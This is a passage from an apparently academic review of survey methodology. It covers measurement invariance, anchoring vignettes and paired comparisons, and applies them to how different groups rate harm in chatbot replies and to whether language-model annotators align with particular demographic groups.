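Surveys about AI have begun to include these tests. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who use chatbots for emotional support. Their questionnaire measures seven traits, including trust in the chatbot, its perceived privacy and how humanlike it seems. Metric invariance held across gender, age, region, social status and education (p between 0.213 and 0.673), though the basic model fitted slightly less well by region, with a CFI of 0.888. They report no scalar test.

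This is enough for the comparisons they make, which concern relationships. For instance, each extra point of perceived privacy went with 0.52 more points of trust among women and 0.37 among men. Suppose women mark every trust question 0.3 points higher than equally trusting men do. Their average trust will be 0.3 points too high. But a woman who considers the chatbot private and one who does not will both be 0.3 points too high, so the difference between them is unaffected, and so is the slope. The study therefore supports the claim that privacy matters more to women's trust, but it could not support a claim that women trust chatbots more or less than men do. (One table counts 660 men and 681 women and another the reverse, so it is worth checking that the labels on the gender result are the right way round.)

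Even when metric invariance holds, a response style that affects both sets of answers can distort slopes, just as it can distort the results of a mediation test. If the habit of agreeing varies more among women than among men, privacy can seem to matter more to women's trust than it does.

Average trust would be hard to compare between countries in any case, because the analysis includes only people who already use chatbots for emotional support. These users made up 59% of valid respondents in the United Kingdom and 20% in France.

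Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested scalar invariance. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. When they treated the six answers as measuring one trait, requiring equal intercepts across countries lowered the CFI by 0.015, which is over the limit. When they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, the CFI fell by 0.009, just within the limit. The two traits correlated at 0.96, so the two models were nearly identical, yet only the second passed. Jungherr and colleagues call the countries' averages approximate and base their main conclusions on relationships within countries.

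Their data also have a nonresponse problem that no invariance test can detect, because the factor model only describes people who answered. In China 6.6% of respondents answered "cannot assess" instead of rating the uses, compared with 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six questions unrated. The French average was 4.97 on a seven-point scale, but it would have been about 4.69 if the people who answered "cannot assess" had averaged 4.

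Other cross-national studies of AI attitudes offer weaker evidence of comparability. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* reports that a single model fit the combined data from young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates very well (a CFI of 0.995). But such a model can fit well even when a question draws higher answers in one country, because the difference is mostly counted as error in that question. The good fit therefore does not show that the countries are comparable. *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers 24 national samples, repeated its analysis using only the questions with enough answers in every country. The results barely changed (a correlation of 0.994), but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that the questions mean the same in every language.

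Researchers usually test translated scales within a single country. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested a Chinese version of an AI attitude scale across gender and academic discipline among 920 students. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, validated a Japanese version of another scale with 3,689 people to enable cross-cultural research. They removed one question that loaded weakly, so anyone comparing Japan with another country would have to remove it from the other country's data too, and then test the remaining questions in both countries together.

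Scalar invariance is achievable. It held across gender, family background and field of study in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), where the CFI fell by at most 0.002 at each step. It also held between the United States and Singapore for a test of media literacy in *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026), though the CFI fell by 0.008. Both are easier cases than a comparison across nine countries and seven or more languages.

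### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Some researchers think the field worries too much about failed tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that invariance often fails because response scales have limits, not because cultures understand questions differently. Suppose two questions average 3.0 and 4.5 out of 5 in one country, and people in a second country are one point higher on the trait. With loadings of 1, the first average rises to 4.0, but the second can reach only 5.0 instead of 5.5. The second question's intercept therefore looks at least half a point too low, even though people in both countries understood the question the same way.

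This is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof of cultural misunderstanding. The averages still aren't comparable, though, because the second question understates the gap between the countries. The ordered-category version of the model also deals with part of the problem, because its hidden response has no upper limit.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute Welzel and colleagues' statistics and their view of what a scale is. In a reflective scale, the trait causes the answers, so they should rise and fall together. In a formative scale, the answers make up the thing being measured, as income and education make up social status, and they need not be related. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for this and ignores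 how it makes checking whether a scale works more difficult. Questions with no common cause can't be used to check each other. *Against the Mainstream*, a response from Welzel's side, maintains that the artifact makes the standard markers of non-invariance inconclusive.

Harm might well be formative, since people who object to insults don't necessarily object to dangerous advice. If so, a factor model of harm could fail even if no one misread a question.

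Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) raise a different objection in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, arguing that group comparisons can be meaningful without any form of invariance. Robitzsch gives reasons in *To Check or Not to Check?*, which describes questions that work differently across groups as "not a bug but an in-built measurement feature". If researchers chose six questions because together they cover people's view of themselves, it is not obvious why men and women should differ equally on all six. On this view, the 0.1 gap in the four-question example correctly describes how the groups differ on those four questions. Partial invariance takes the fourth question out of the comparison of averages, so it compares the groups only on the other three.

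Robitzsch also considers invariance insufficient, because an influence that affects every question equally goes undetected, as the example with four raised intercepts shows. A failed test also does not show why invariance fails. In *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is one reason researchers rarely run these tests.

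The two sides are partly answering different questions. A developer who wants to know how many people in each country will call a reply harmful can use the raw averages, and invariance is irrelevant. But if a gap between countries comes from a single oddly translated question, the developer would be wrong to conclude from it that one country cares more about harm, and the objections to invariance testing don't justify that conclusion.

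### One harm question or several

Most harm datasets ask for a single overall rating, so there is no way to test whether a trait gap explains the difference between two groups. With four questions, the groups differ in four averages, and one trait gap has to account for all of them, which leaves three degrees of freedom to test the model. With one question, a trait gap can always account for the single difference. A gap of 0.4 points could come from a trait gap of 0.5 with a loading of 0.8, or from an intercept 0.4 higher with no trait gap, and both explanations fit perfectly.

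Having the same people rate hundreds of conversations helps only partly, because they answer the same question about every conversation. If "harmful" is a stronger word in one language than in another, all the ratings shift together, and the shift shows up in a DIF test only as a difference in strictness.

Asking several questions about each conversation, like the ten in the Berkeley hate speech survey, would also let researchers test the wording. If one group gave higher ratings for "offensive" but not for "likely to get someone hurt" or "insulting to a group of people", the word "offensive" would be the first thing to check. If the gap were similar on all the questions, a problem with one word would be a poor explanation.

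Surveys should word some questions in the opposite direction so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Suppose two groups see the same harm in a reply and would both give 3 out of 5 to "This reply is harmful" and to "This reply is safe", but group B's habit of agreeing raises each of its answers to 3.3. Reversing the second answer, so that high numbers mean harm, turns it into 2.7, and group B's average becomes 3.0, the same as group A's. If group B really saw more harm and answered 3.3 and 2.7, its average after reversing would be 3.3. DICES had no reversed questions.

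Such a survey would need far more raters per group than the 21 to 25 in some DICES groups; the smallest group in Amat-Lefort and colleagues' comparisons had 190 people. The survey might also fail the scalar test. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) found that even questions about why people do paid online tasks lacked full scalar invariance across countries, and recommended comparing averages only after adjusting for the unequal intercepts.

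Even if a survey passed, one group might still need less harm than another before calling a reply harmful, and more safety before calling it safe. Its answers to every question, whether about harm or safety, would then match those of a group that sees more harm in the same replies.

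## Anchoring vignettes: from political surveys to harm ratings

Anchoring vignettes are meant to separate differences in thresholds from differences in perceived severity. They are short descriptions of fixed situations, which people rate on the same scale as the survey's main subject. Because everyone rates the same situations, a difference between two people's ratings should show how each of them uses the scale. The analyst can then remove that difference from their other answers.

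### Political say in China and Mexico

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes because people's ratings of their own lives can be badly misleading. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is very poor, report the least.

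The main example compares 430 people in China with 551 in Mexico, surveyed in 2002. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say, by 0.67 standard deviations with age, sex and education held constant.

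The same people also rated five invented characters, none of whom had clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say in government, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". In China, 40% of respondents rated their own say below his. After King and colleagues adjusted for the ratings of the characters, Chinese respondents' say was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of Mexican respondents.

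The published coefficients show how the reversal comes about. For a 40-year-old woman with six years of schooling, they imply these figures:

| | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| Her own say, on the corrected scale | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Moses's say | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Threshold between "no say" and "little say" | 0.55 | −0.51 |
| Chance that she reports no say for herself | 53% | 27% |
| Chance that she reports no say for Moses | 46% | 8% |

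The Chinese woman is half as likely as the Mexican woman to report having no say. But she is also very unlikely to rate Moses that way, which suggests that her threshold for "a little" say is lower.

The correction depends on both groups picturing Moses in the same way. To a Mexican respondent, a man who can't vote may seem denied something everyone else has. Chinese respondents may have learned little from the same detail about how much say he had, because China has no direct national elections. If Chinese respondents pictured all five characters as having 0.36 standard deviations more say than Mexican respondents did, the corrected gap would be zero. About a third of the total change, from +0.67 to −0.36, would then come from differences in what people pictured rather than in how they used the scale.

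There is no direct measure of political say, so King and colleagues judged the corrected ranking by what they already knew about the two countries. They had a better check for eyesight. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, respondents rated how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, and half of them took an eye chart test. The test showed clearly worse eyesight in China. The raw ratings showed almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations), while the corrected ratings put the Chinese respondents 0.46 standard deviations worse. The corrected ratings matched the test on direction, but the chart uses a different scale, so it can't confirm the size of the difference.

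### Correcting by rank

The simplest correction replaces each numerical answer with its place relative to the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five places: below the lower one (1), equal to it (2), between the two (3), equal to the higher one (4) and above it (5). Each further vignette adds two more places.

Suppose raters score a chatbot reply for harm from 1 to 5, along with two vignettes. In the milder one, a chatbot mocks a user's cooking. In the more severe one, it tells a user to stop taking prescribed heart medicine. Six raters might answer as follows:

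| Rater | Milder vignette | More severe vignette | Reply | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | Anything from 1 to 5 |
| F | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Rater B gives the reply a higher number than rater A does but ranks it lower relative to the vignettes. Rater A puts it above the vignette in which a chatbot mocks someone's cooking, and rater B puts it level with that vignette.

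Raters C and D give both vignettes the same score. The tie doesn't affect rater D's rank, because rater D scores the reply as worse than both vignettes. Rater C gives the reply the same score as both, which means rank 2 by comparison with the milder vignette and rank 4 by comparison with the more severe one, so the correction can only narrow the rank to between 2 and 4. Raters E and F score the vignettes in the opposite order from the one the researcher intended. Rater E scores the reply below the "milder" vignette and above the "more severe" one, which is consistent with every rank.

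The upper limit of the scale also distorts the ranks. Rater B gave the more severe vignette a 5, the highest rating, so B cannot rate any reply above it, and B's ranks stop at 4. A group with many raters like B would have fewer replies in the top rank even if its members saw the same harm as everyone else.

*Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2006) develops methods for choosing vignettes and analyzing such ambiguous answers. Wand, King and Lau's *anchors* applies them to a survey in which 3,500 people rated their own political freedom and that of six characters. Many answers were ambiguous. 233 people gave all six characters the same rating, and of the rest, only 773 reversed no pair in the researchers' order. For example, the researchers had ranked Kay, who publishes criticism of the government in newspapers, as freer than Michael, who criticizes it to anyone who will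 listen. But 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer, and the rest rated them equal. Swapping this pair and one other in the researchers' order raised the number of people with no reversals to 1,246.

An analyst can drop the ambiguous ranks, spread them evenly over the possible values or allocate them with a statistical model. When Wand and colleagues compared two regions using all six vignettes, the methods gave quite different results. With three well-chosen vignettes, most of the methods agreed. Adding vignettes can therefore make the results depend more on the analyst's assumptions, because people have more chances to tie or reverse a pair.

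For harm ratings, a reversal can be more informative than a rank, because a response style that gives higher numbers to worse content can't reverse two vignettes. Rater E's reversal may come from carelessness or from a sincere view that mockery is worse than bad medical advice. If one group reversed a pair much more often than another, and carelessness was equally common in both, the groups would differ in how they read or judge the vignettes.

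### A model with different thresholds for different people

The rank correction works only for people who have rated the vignettes. King and colleagues also built a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from just a sample of respondents. It is a version of ordered probit, a regression for answers that come in ordered categories:

- A person perceives their own level as μ plus random noise, where μ depends on characteristics such as country, age and education.
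- Everyone perceives vignette j as θⱼ plus random noise.
- A person gives answer k if what they perceive lies between the thresholds τₖ₋₁ and τₖ.

The thresholds also depend on the person's characteristics, V:

τ₁ = γ₁V, and τₖ = τₖ₋₁ + exp(γₖV) for the later thresholds

The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. Without vignettes, a country's effect on μ would be almost impossible to separate from its effect on the thresholds, just as severity and threshold were in the ten-conversation example. The vignette ratings help separate them because each vignette's θⱼ is the same in every country, so in the model, any difference between countries in these ratings comes from the thresholds.

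King and colleagues give a simpler version without the noise and categories. If y is the rating being corrected and z₁ and z₂ are the ratings of the lower and higher vignettes, the corrected level is (y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁). Rater A's reply gets (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, halfway between the vignettes, and rater B's gets (4 − 4)/(5 − 4) = 0.

In the full model, two people with the same country, age, sex and education have the same thresholds. The model would therefore miss a person's habit of choosing extreme ratings if that habit were unrelated to these traits. Harm studies could avoid this limitation because their raters score dozens or hundreds of items. Adding five vignettes to the 350 conversations in DICES would have increased the number of items by less than 2%, and every rater could have rated all five.

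### Two assumptions

Both corrections assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing under study, so the model uses one set of thresholds for both kinds of rating. Someone who feels inferior to other people might violate this assumption by requiring much more influence before claiming "some say" for themselves than before granting it to Moses. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a vignette at the same level, apart from random error, so the model gives each θⱼ a single value for all respondents.

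*Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England, with samples of 1,782 for memory and concentration and 1,280 for mobility. Each person rated their own difficulties and those of three characters. The mobility characters ranged from Robert, who gets tired after walking a kilometer, to Tom, whose legs are so swollen that walking around the house is an effort.

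To test response consistency, Bago d'Uva and colleagues needed a second way to find people's thresholds. They used nine memory and reasoning tests for cognition, and walking speed and specific physical difficulties for mobility. If two groups do equally well on these measures but rate themselves differently, their thresholds for rating themselves presumably differ. The researchers then checked whether these thresholds matched the ones from the vignettes.

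The test of vignette equivalence compares vignettes with each other. If everyone pictures Robert and Tom the same way, every group should perceive the same distance between them. A group that perceives a larger distance must picture at least one of them differently.

| Test | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds for oneself and the vignettes | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Same distances between thresholds (a weaker test) | p = 0.287 | p = 0.026 |
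| Same distances between vignettes | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |

The data rejected both assumptions for both kinds of health, although the weaker test of response consistency found no violation for cognition. That test is useful because it is still valid if the memory tests miss some real differences between people, as they may well do.

People under 65 who were not working illustrate how response consistency can fail. They reported more trouble with memory and concentration than working people with the same test scores, but they did not rate the characters more strictly. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, because someone without a job has a reason to stress their own poor health but no reason to exaggerate anyone else's. They concede that the tests may have missed abilities that help people keep working.

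Some of the clearest rejections of response consistency were for ethnicity, but they deserve little weight because about 99% of each sample was white. The comparison group had roughly 20 people for cognition and 15 for mobility.

More than 93% of respondents put the characters in the expected order, but agreement about order does not establish equivalence. Even a perfect result on the distance test would not establish it. If one group pictured all three characters as worse off than another group did, and by the same amount, this even gap would leave the distances between the characters unchanged.

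The correction did not help in practice either. The correlation between people's model-predicted self-ratings and the objective measure fell from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. These falls are small, but a working correction should have raised the correlations. Bago d’Uva and colleagues mention another study in which vignettes brought self-reports of drinking closer to an objective measure, possibly because drinking is a narrower concept than health.

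The eyesight study probably had a different result because people in China and Slovakia used the scale very differently, so even a rough correction helped. Within England, scale use may differ so little that errors in the vignettes matter more. The English result is more relevant to most harm datasets, which compare groups within one or two countries. However, vignettes have larger problems between countries. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, a study of eight low- and middle-income countries, found that both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa, and failed within others, mainly in Asia.

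*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) found that people who share a culture can still use response scales differently. It used vignettes in three national surveys of Qatari citizens, an unusually homogeneous population, with questions about economic well-being and political say. Scale use varied with age, sex, education and social class, enough to change the study's conclusions. If the same is true of harm ratings, two racial groups could differ in scale use only because one sample is younger or better educated. The Qatari result depends on old and young respondents picturing the vignettes the same way, which the English study gives some reason to doubt.

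### Replies and advice on design

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a Q&A on Gary King's website, argues that correcting self-ratings with vignettes can help even when response consistency fails. Suppose a habit adds 0.5 points to a person's self-rating and 0.4 to their vignette ratings. Subtracting the vignette ratings from the self-rating leaves an error of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The correction increases the error only if the habit shifts the vignette ratings in the opposite direction or more than twice as much as the self-rating. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that this is rare because the same person answers both questions.

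This is a reasonable defense against small failures of response consistency, but not against failures of vignette equivalence. If a group also pictures the vignettes as 0.6 points worse than other people do, the correction subtracts that difference as well, and an error of +0.5 becomes −0.5.

Much of the practical advice is to place vignettes close to the answers people give about themselves, preferably with one on each side. *Anchoring Vignettes* points out that a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day would be useless for measuring mobility, because everyone would give it the same rating. King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes but found that the first two or three, if well chosen, brought most of the benefit. They recommend concrete descriptions, a random order and pretests in which people explain their answers. In one pretest, some respondents in sub-Saharan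 Africa judged a person who could run 20 kilometers to be less healthy than someone who could run only five, because they thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar.

*Anchoring Vignettes* recommended asking people about themselves first, because reading the vignettes beforehand would influence their answers. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested the order in randomized experiments and recommended putting the vignettes first. Reading them first led people to define the scale more similarly, and Hopkins and King regard this order as a better way of explaining the question.

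In a harm study, this benefit could become a problem, because raters who first read five examples may take them as a guide to what the researchers mean by "harmful". If the examples are all about violence and dangerous advice, a rater who would otherwise have rated a condescending reply as harmful may conclude that condescension does not count. The groups' ratings would then be more alike because the raters had picked up a definition from the vignettes. This is fine if the aim is to apply a fixed policy, but not if it is to find out what different groups consider harmful.

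*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, found that the two assumptions conflict. Detailed descriptions help people picture a character in the same way. But each detail may make the character less like the respondent, who may then use the scale differently for the character than for themselves. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* adds that long texts tire people and lengthen surveys, and proposes pictures instead. Harm raters already read long exchanges written by strangers, so both problems should be milder for them.

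### Harm vignettes contain the judgment in dispute

A limited search found no study that used anchoring vignettes on ratings of AI outputs. One reason to try them is that *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that some groups use the ends of an image-harm scale more, while others use the middle more.

Response consistency should be easier to achieve for harm than for health. Harm raters judge a chatbot's reply in both the vignettes and the other items, whereas health survey respondents rate both themselves and invented people. If the vignettes look like ordinary conversations, raters need not know which items are vignettes.

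Vignette equivalence is much harder. The descriptions fix Moses's situation and the distance Robert can walk, but the harm in a vignette depends partly on how much a rater thinks the facts matter. *Anchoring Vignettes* concedes that the method "clearly does not work" in educational testing, because students' answers to a common question reflect what they know as well as how they respond to the wording. Similarly, answers to a harm vignette reflect raters' values as well as their use of the scale.

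In King and colleagues' surveys, respondents differ in how much political say they have, while the vignette characters are the same for everyone. In a harm study, the AI replies being rated are also the same for everyone. If identical text means that all raters must perceive the vignettes alike, they must perceive every reply alike too, and any difference in ratings would be scale use by definition. A harm vignette is therefore useful only if the groups agree about it while remaining free to disagree about other content. Such a vignette is an anchor item, and the researcher has to justify choosing it as they would any other anchor item.

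The table below shows what the rank correction does in several situations. The numbers are average ratings from 1 to 5, without noise:

| | Milder vignette | More severe vignette | Reply | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Group B, if its thresholds are lower | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B, if it cares more about all harm | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B, if it cares more about the reply's subject | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
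| Group B, if it cares more about the vignettes' subject | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When group B only has lower thresholds, the correction rightly removes the gap. When B cares more about all harm, the ratings are the same as in the first case, so the correction removes a real disagreement. When B cares more about the reply's subject, the correction rightly ranks the reply higher for B. In the last row, the groups agree about the reply, but B sees more harm in what the vignettes describe, so the correction wrongly makes B appear to see less harm in the reply.

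The subject of the vignettes therefore determines which disagreements the correction can find. A researcher studying racist content might use vignettes about dangerous medical advice and assume that the groups agree about those. Even that assumption would need evidence, because raters in DICES may have applied the rules on medical advice differently.

King and colleagues advise changing the characters' names to match each respondent's culture and sex, so that people imagine someone like themselves. In a harm vignette about an insult to a named person, changing the name changes the victim. This matters because Black and white raters in the Berkeley corpus reacted differently depending on which race a comment targeted. If the names were matched, each group would rate an insult to one of its own members, and if everyone saw the same name, the victim would be an insider for some raters and an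 outsider for others. Vignettes in which the victim's identity is unknown or irrelevant would be safer.

The closest precedent comes from ratings of politicians. John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey's older method assumed that all voters perceive a politician's ideology identically, so it attributed the remaining differences in ratings to how voters used the scale. *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* (Jessee 2020) used vignettes to avoid making that assumption about the politicians themselves. It found that most of the variation in Americans' ratings came from different perceptions. Democrats and Republicans saw Republican politicians similarly but disagreed strongly about Democratic politicians and the Supreme Court.

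Jessee's result shows that vignettes can reveal disagreement about a common object as well as remove it. But the method suits ideology better than harm. People can agree on how liberal a politician's policies are even if some admire the policies and others detest them. It is harder for raters to separate how harmful a reply is from how much they object to it.

### Extreme cases, neutral vignettes and paired comparisons

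Using only clear-cut cases, such as a recipe for soup and detailed help with a murder, would help protect vignette equivalence because groups would probably agree about them. But researchers would learn little about thresholds from vignettes that nearly everyone rates alike. In the earlier example of two groups with identical perceptions, the last threshold was at 2 in group A and at 1 in group B. For a vignette with a severity of 1.5, 38% of group A and 62% of group B would choose the top answer, and about 60 raters per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. For a vignette with a severity of 6, the figures would be 98.2% and 99.3%, and the study would need about 1,500 raters per group.

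The example prompts at the two ends of the PluriHarms scale have a similar limitation. King and colleagues think labeling the ends of a scale helps but is often not enough. Extreme cases can also hide disagreement. Two groups may both give the murder request a 5 even though one considers it far worse than the other does, because 5 is the highest rating. A researcher needs vignettes of moderate severity to locate the middle thresholds, and these are the vignettes that groups are most likely to judge differently.

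Vignettes without moral content avoid the problem of conflicting values. For example, raters could judge how dark each of several gray squares is, using the same five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". If one group chose the first and last answers more often for identical squares, this would be good evidence of a response style, and the researcher could correct the harm ratings for it.

The weakness of this approach is that it may violate response consistency. King and colleagues assume that a person uses the scale in the same way for a question and for the vignettes written for it, but they allow the person to use the scale differently for other questions. A general preference for extreme answers probably carries over from gray squares to harm, but ratings of gray squares would not show a low threshold for the word "harmful". Someone may apply that word to the slightest risk while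 using "dark" like everyone else.

Using both kinds of vignette would narrow the possible explanations. Suppose group B rates a set of replies 0.5 points higher than group A does, harm vignettes on other subjects 0.5 points higher, and the squares 0.1 points higher. A general habit of choosing high numbers plausibly explains 0.1 points of the gap on the replies. The other 0.4 could come from greater concern about harm or from a broader use of the word "harmful". If group B instead rated the harm vignettes only 0.1 points higher, neither a general habit nor a broader use of the word would explain the remaining 0.4, which would be specific to the replies.

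Paired comparisons avoid the scale altogether. The rater sees two replies and picks the more harmful one, so no thresholds are involved. The usual model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each reply a severity s:

logit P(reply i chosen over reply j) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Only the difference between the two replies matters, so a group that sees every reply as one logit worse makes the same choices as before. In the ten-conversation example, the even gap would disappear whether it came from values or thresholds, but the concentrated gap would remain. If asked to choose between one of the seven conversations and one of the three, group A would pick each half the time. Group B would pick the one from the three about 80% of the time, because a difference of 1.39 logits means odds of four to one.

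Paired comparisons are therefore good for finding out which kinds of content a group considers relatively worse, but they can't show whether the group cares more about harm in general. They also don't correct for differences in how raters understand the content, since a rater who doesn't recognize a slur will rank the reply containing it too low on harm. When a pair compares an insult with dangerous advice, the choice depends on how the rater weighs two different harms. This is useful for studying values, provided the analyst doesn't fit one ranking to all groups.

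In surveys, Hopkins and King found that asking people to compare themselves directly with a character in a single question produced inconsistent and less informative answers. *Anchoring Vignettes* likewise reports that asking people whether they were higher or lower than each character did not fully correct for differences in how they used the scale. Comparing two replies on the same screen may be easier than comparing oneself with an invented person, but researchers would have to check this by repeating some pairs.

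Comparisons also take more judgments. The 350 conversations in DICES form 61,075 possible pairs. Raters would not need to see them all, because the model can combine overlapping pairs into one ranking. But estimates for small groups would again be imprecise.

A developer can't decide which replies to block from a ranking alone, because a ranking doesn't show where the unacceptable replies begin. The developer could ask each group to mark the point in its own ranking where replies become unsafe, but this reintroduces a threshold. If two groups agree on the ranking but group B marks a milder reply as the first unsafe one, B may want stricter limits or may use the word "unsafe" more broadly. Asking whether the system should refuse to give the reply would at least tie the answer to a decision, although people who consider a reply equally harmful can still disagree about whether a chatbot should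 refuse to give it.

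## Do AI models side with some groups? Testing claims about pluralistic alignment

A language model's harm ratings also depend on a threshold. Researchers often find that a model's ratings match one group's better than another's, and some conclude that the model shares that group's values. The match could also occur because the model and the group use the rating scale similarly. Suppose a model rates four comments 1, 2, 3 and 4. Group A gives the same ratings, while group B perceives the same severity but rates each comment one point higher. The model matches all of group A's ratings and none of group B's, yet its ratings correlate perfectly with both. Some studies count exact matches and others use distances or correlations, so they can reach different conclusions from the same data.

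### White, female or Asian American?

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) lists several conflicting findings. Sun and colleagues found that models agreed best with White raters and with women on POPQUORN, a collection of ratings of Reddit comments and workplace emails. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude on the same collection. Both models were also closer to White raters than to Black raters, but not closer to women than to men. On a different dataset, Santy and colleagues found that GPT-4's hate speech labels agreed best with those of Asian Americans.

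The human ratings explain part of the confusion about gender. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced POPQUORN, found that Black raters judged the comments significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, but that men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. If men and women give nearly the same ratings, a model can't be much closer to one group than the other, and a small change in the sample can reverse which group it appears closer to. In their sample, Schäfer and colleagues kept only three of the about eight ratings per comment.

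### Five datasets and the gaps that survive

Alipour and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with 219,359 ratings. For each comment, they averaged the ratings from each group, rounded the result and correlated it with the model's rating. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
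| Berkeley hate speech corpus | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five datasets. Gender differences changed direction, and the models did not agree especially well with Asian raters.

However, these correlations favor large groups. An average of many people's ratings contains less noise than one person's rating, so a model will correlate more strongly with it. About 79% of the POPQUORN ratings come from White raters and 13% from Black raters, which means a typical comment has six or seven White raters and one Black rater. Suppose GPT-4o mini's ratings correlate at 0.42 with those of any single rater, whatever their race, and that any two raters correlate at 0.3 with each other (a figure chosen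 for illustration). Its correlation with the average of seven raters is then

0.42 × √(7 / (1 + 6 × 0.3)) = 0.66

This is nearly the reported figure for White raters, although the model in this example agrees equally well with everyone. Significance tests on the correlations don't correct for this effect of group size. But group size can't explain every gap. In NLPositionality, Hispanic raters gave only slightly more of the ratings than Black raters (9% and 7%), yet the correlation was 0.59 for Hispanic raters and 0.41 for Black raters.

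Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression that avoids the problem, because it considers each rating separately and asks whether the model gave exactly the same one. A second version adds controls for how much raters disagreed about the comment, how high each rater's rating was compared with others' ratings of the same comment, how close it was to the average for the rater's own group, and the rating itself. Converted to odds ratios, the results are:

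| Comparison | Demographics only | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, compared with White | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Asian raters, compared with White | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with White | 1.05 (not significant) | 0.96 (not significant) |
| Women, compared with men | 0.98 (not significant) | 0.96 |

The gaps for Black and Asian raters remain after the controls are added, and a very small gap for women appears. None of these gaps is large. The models matched about 60% of ratings exactly, and an odds ratio of 0.89 would lower that to about 57%. Demographics alone explained little of the variation in matches (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, compared with 0.213 when the controls were included).

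Alipour and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how high a person's ratings are relative to other people's. It could reflect concern about offensive language or a habit of choosing high numbers, so controlling for it removes some of both. But sensitivity is a poor explanation for why the models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters. The models agreed more with sensitive raters, and the Black raters in POPQUORN were the more sensitive group, so sensitivity alone should have made the models agree more with them.

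The control for agreement within groups may exaggerate the gap. When only one Black person rated a comment, that person's rating is the group average, so the two agree perfectly. Unless Alipour and colleagues excluded such cases, many Black raters seem to belong to a group that agrees closely. The regression then predicts that the models will match these raters more often, and the shortfall appears as an effect of race.

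### Disagreement among people

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that underrepresenting particular groups "is not a substantial concern". They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with three prompts each on four tasks. Disagreement among the human raters was a far better predictor of whether a model would match a person's rating than that person's race, gender or education. The models matched White raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-White raters more often on toxicity in NLPositionality.

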